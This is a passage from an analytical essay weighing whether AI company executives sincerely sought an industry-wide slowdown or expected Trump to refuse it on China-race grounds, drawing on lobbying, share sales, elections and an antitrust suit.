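One interpretation is that the security argument now has its own supporters in government, and companies that helped promote it can no longer get them to drop it. Another is that the executives asked for a slowdown because they knew they wouldn't get one, so the request improved their reputations without requiring them to give up much.

The first reading fits Trump's behavior in September well. Four of the industry's most important people told him that speed had become dangerous, and he answered by citing the race with China. The reading also fits OpenAI's experience. Fourteen months after OpenAI warned the White House about China, Trump took the argument further than the company wanted by using it to put off the kind of voluntary testing OpenAI had offered.

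But the phrase "its own supporters" needs qualifying, because Sacks was a private investor by May, and his call seems to have decided whether the order was signed. Semafor reported that industry opponents of the order succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That suggests that officials and one part of the industry together defeated another part. It doesn't show that the argument would last if no business had an interest in it.

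The cynical reading also has some merit. Trump's words in May had given the executives good reason to expect a refusal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose, with the midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders calling for a forced pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead.

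That last point explains Anthropic better than it explains the other companies. According to Karpf, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, so a slowdown that kept the companies in their current positions would have hurt OpenAI. The executives had also seen Trump sign an order in June after some of them pressed him, so they could not be certain that he would refuse. The statements also had downsides for the companies. OpenAI postponed a share sale that could have raised a great deal of money, though it may have had other reasons for waiting, and all four companies ended up in court. Anthropic let outside evaluators in without waiting for the government, although evaluators alone do not slow a company down.

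The September statements look sincere enough to count as a real change of position for Anthropic and, less clearly, for OpenAI. Musk's three words and Hassabis's general approval are too little to judge by. The refusal shows that the China argument no longer depends on these companies, though it may still depend on other businesses.

Better evidence may arrive soon. Since Democrats won control of Congress in November, executives can be less confident that Washington will turn them down, although Trump could still veto a bill. The cynical reading will become hard to defend if the companies' lobbyists support a law that limits the pace of all frontier developers, and keep supporting it when it looks likely to pass. That reading will look much more plausible if they work to weaken the law, or if Greg Brockman of OpenAI keeps funding candidates who oppose such laws. The antitrust suit could also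 help, because a court might order the companies to hand over messages in which the executives discussed what they expected Trump to say.

The most informative test for the government would be an offer from Beijing to accept the same limits, with a reliable way to check them. A president who had refused a slowdown only because China would not join should then be willing to consider one. If he still refused, competition with China was probably not his main reason.
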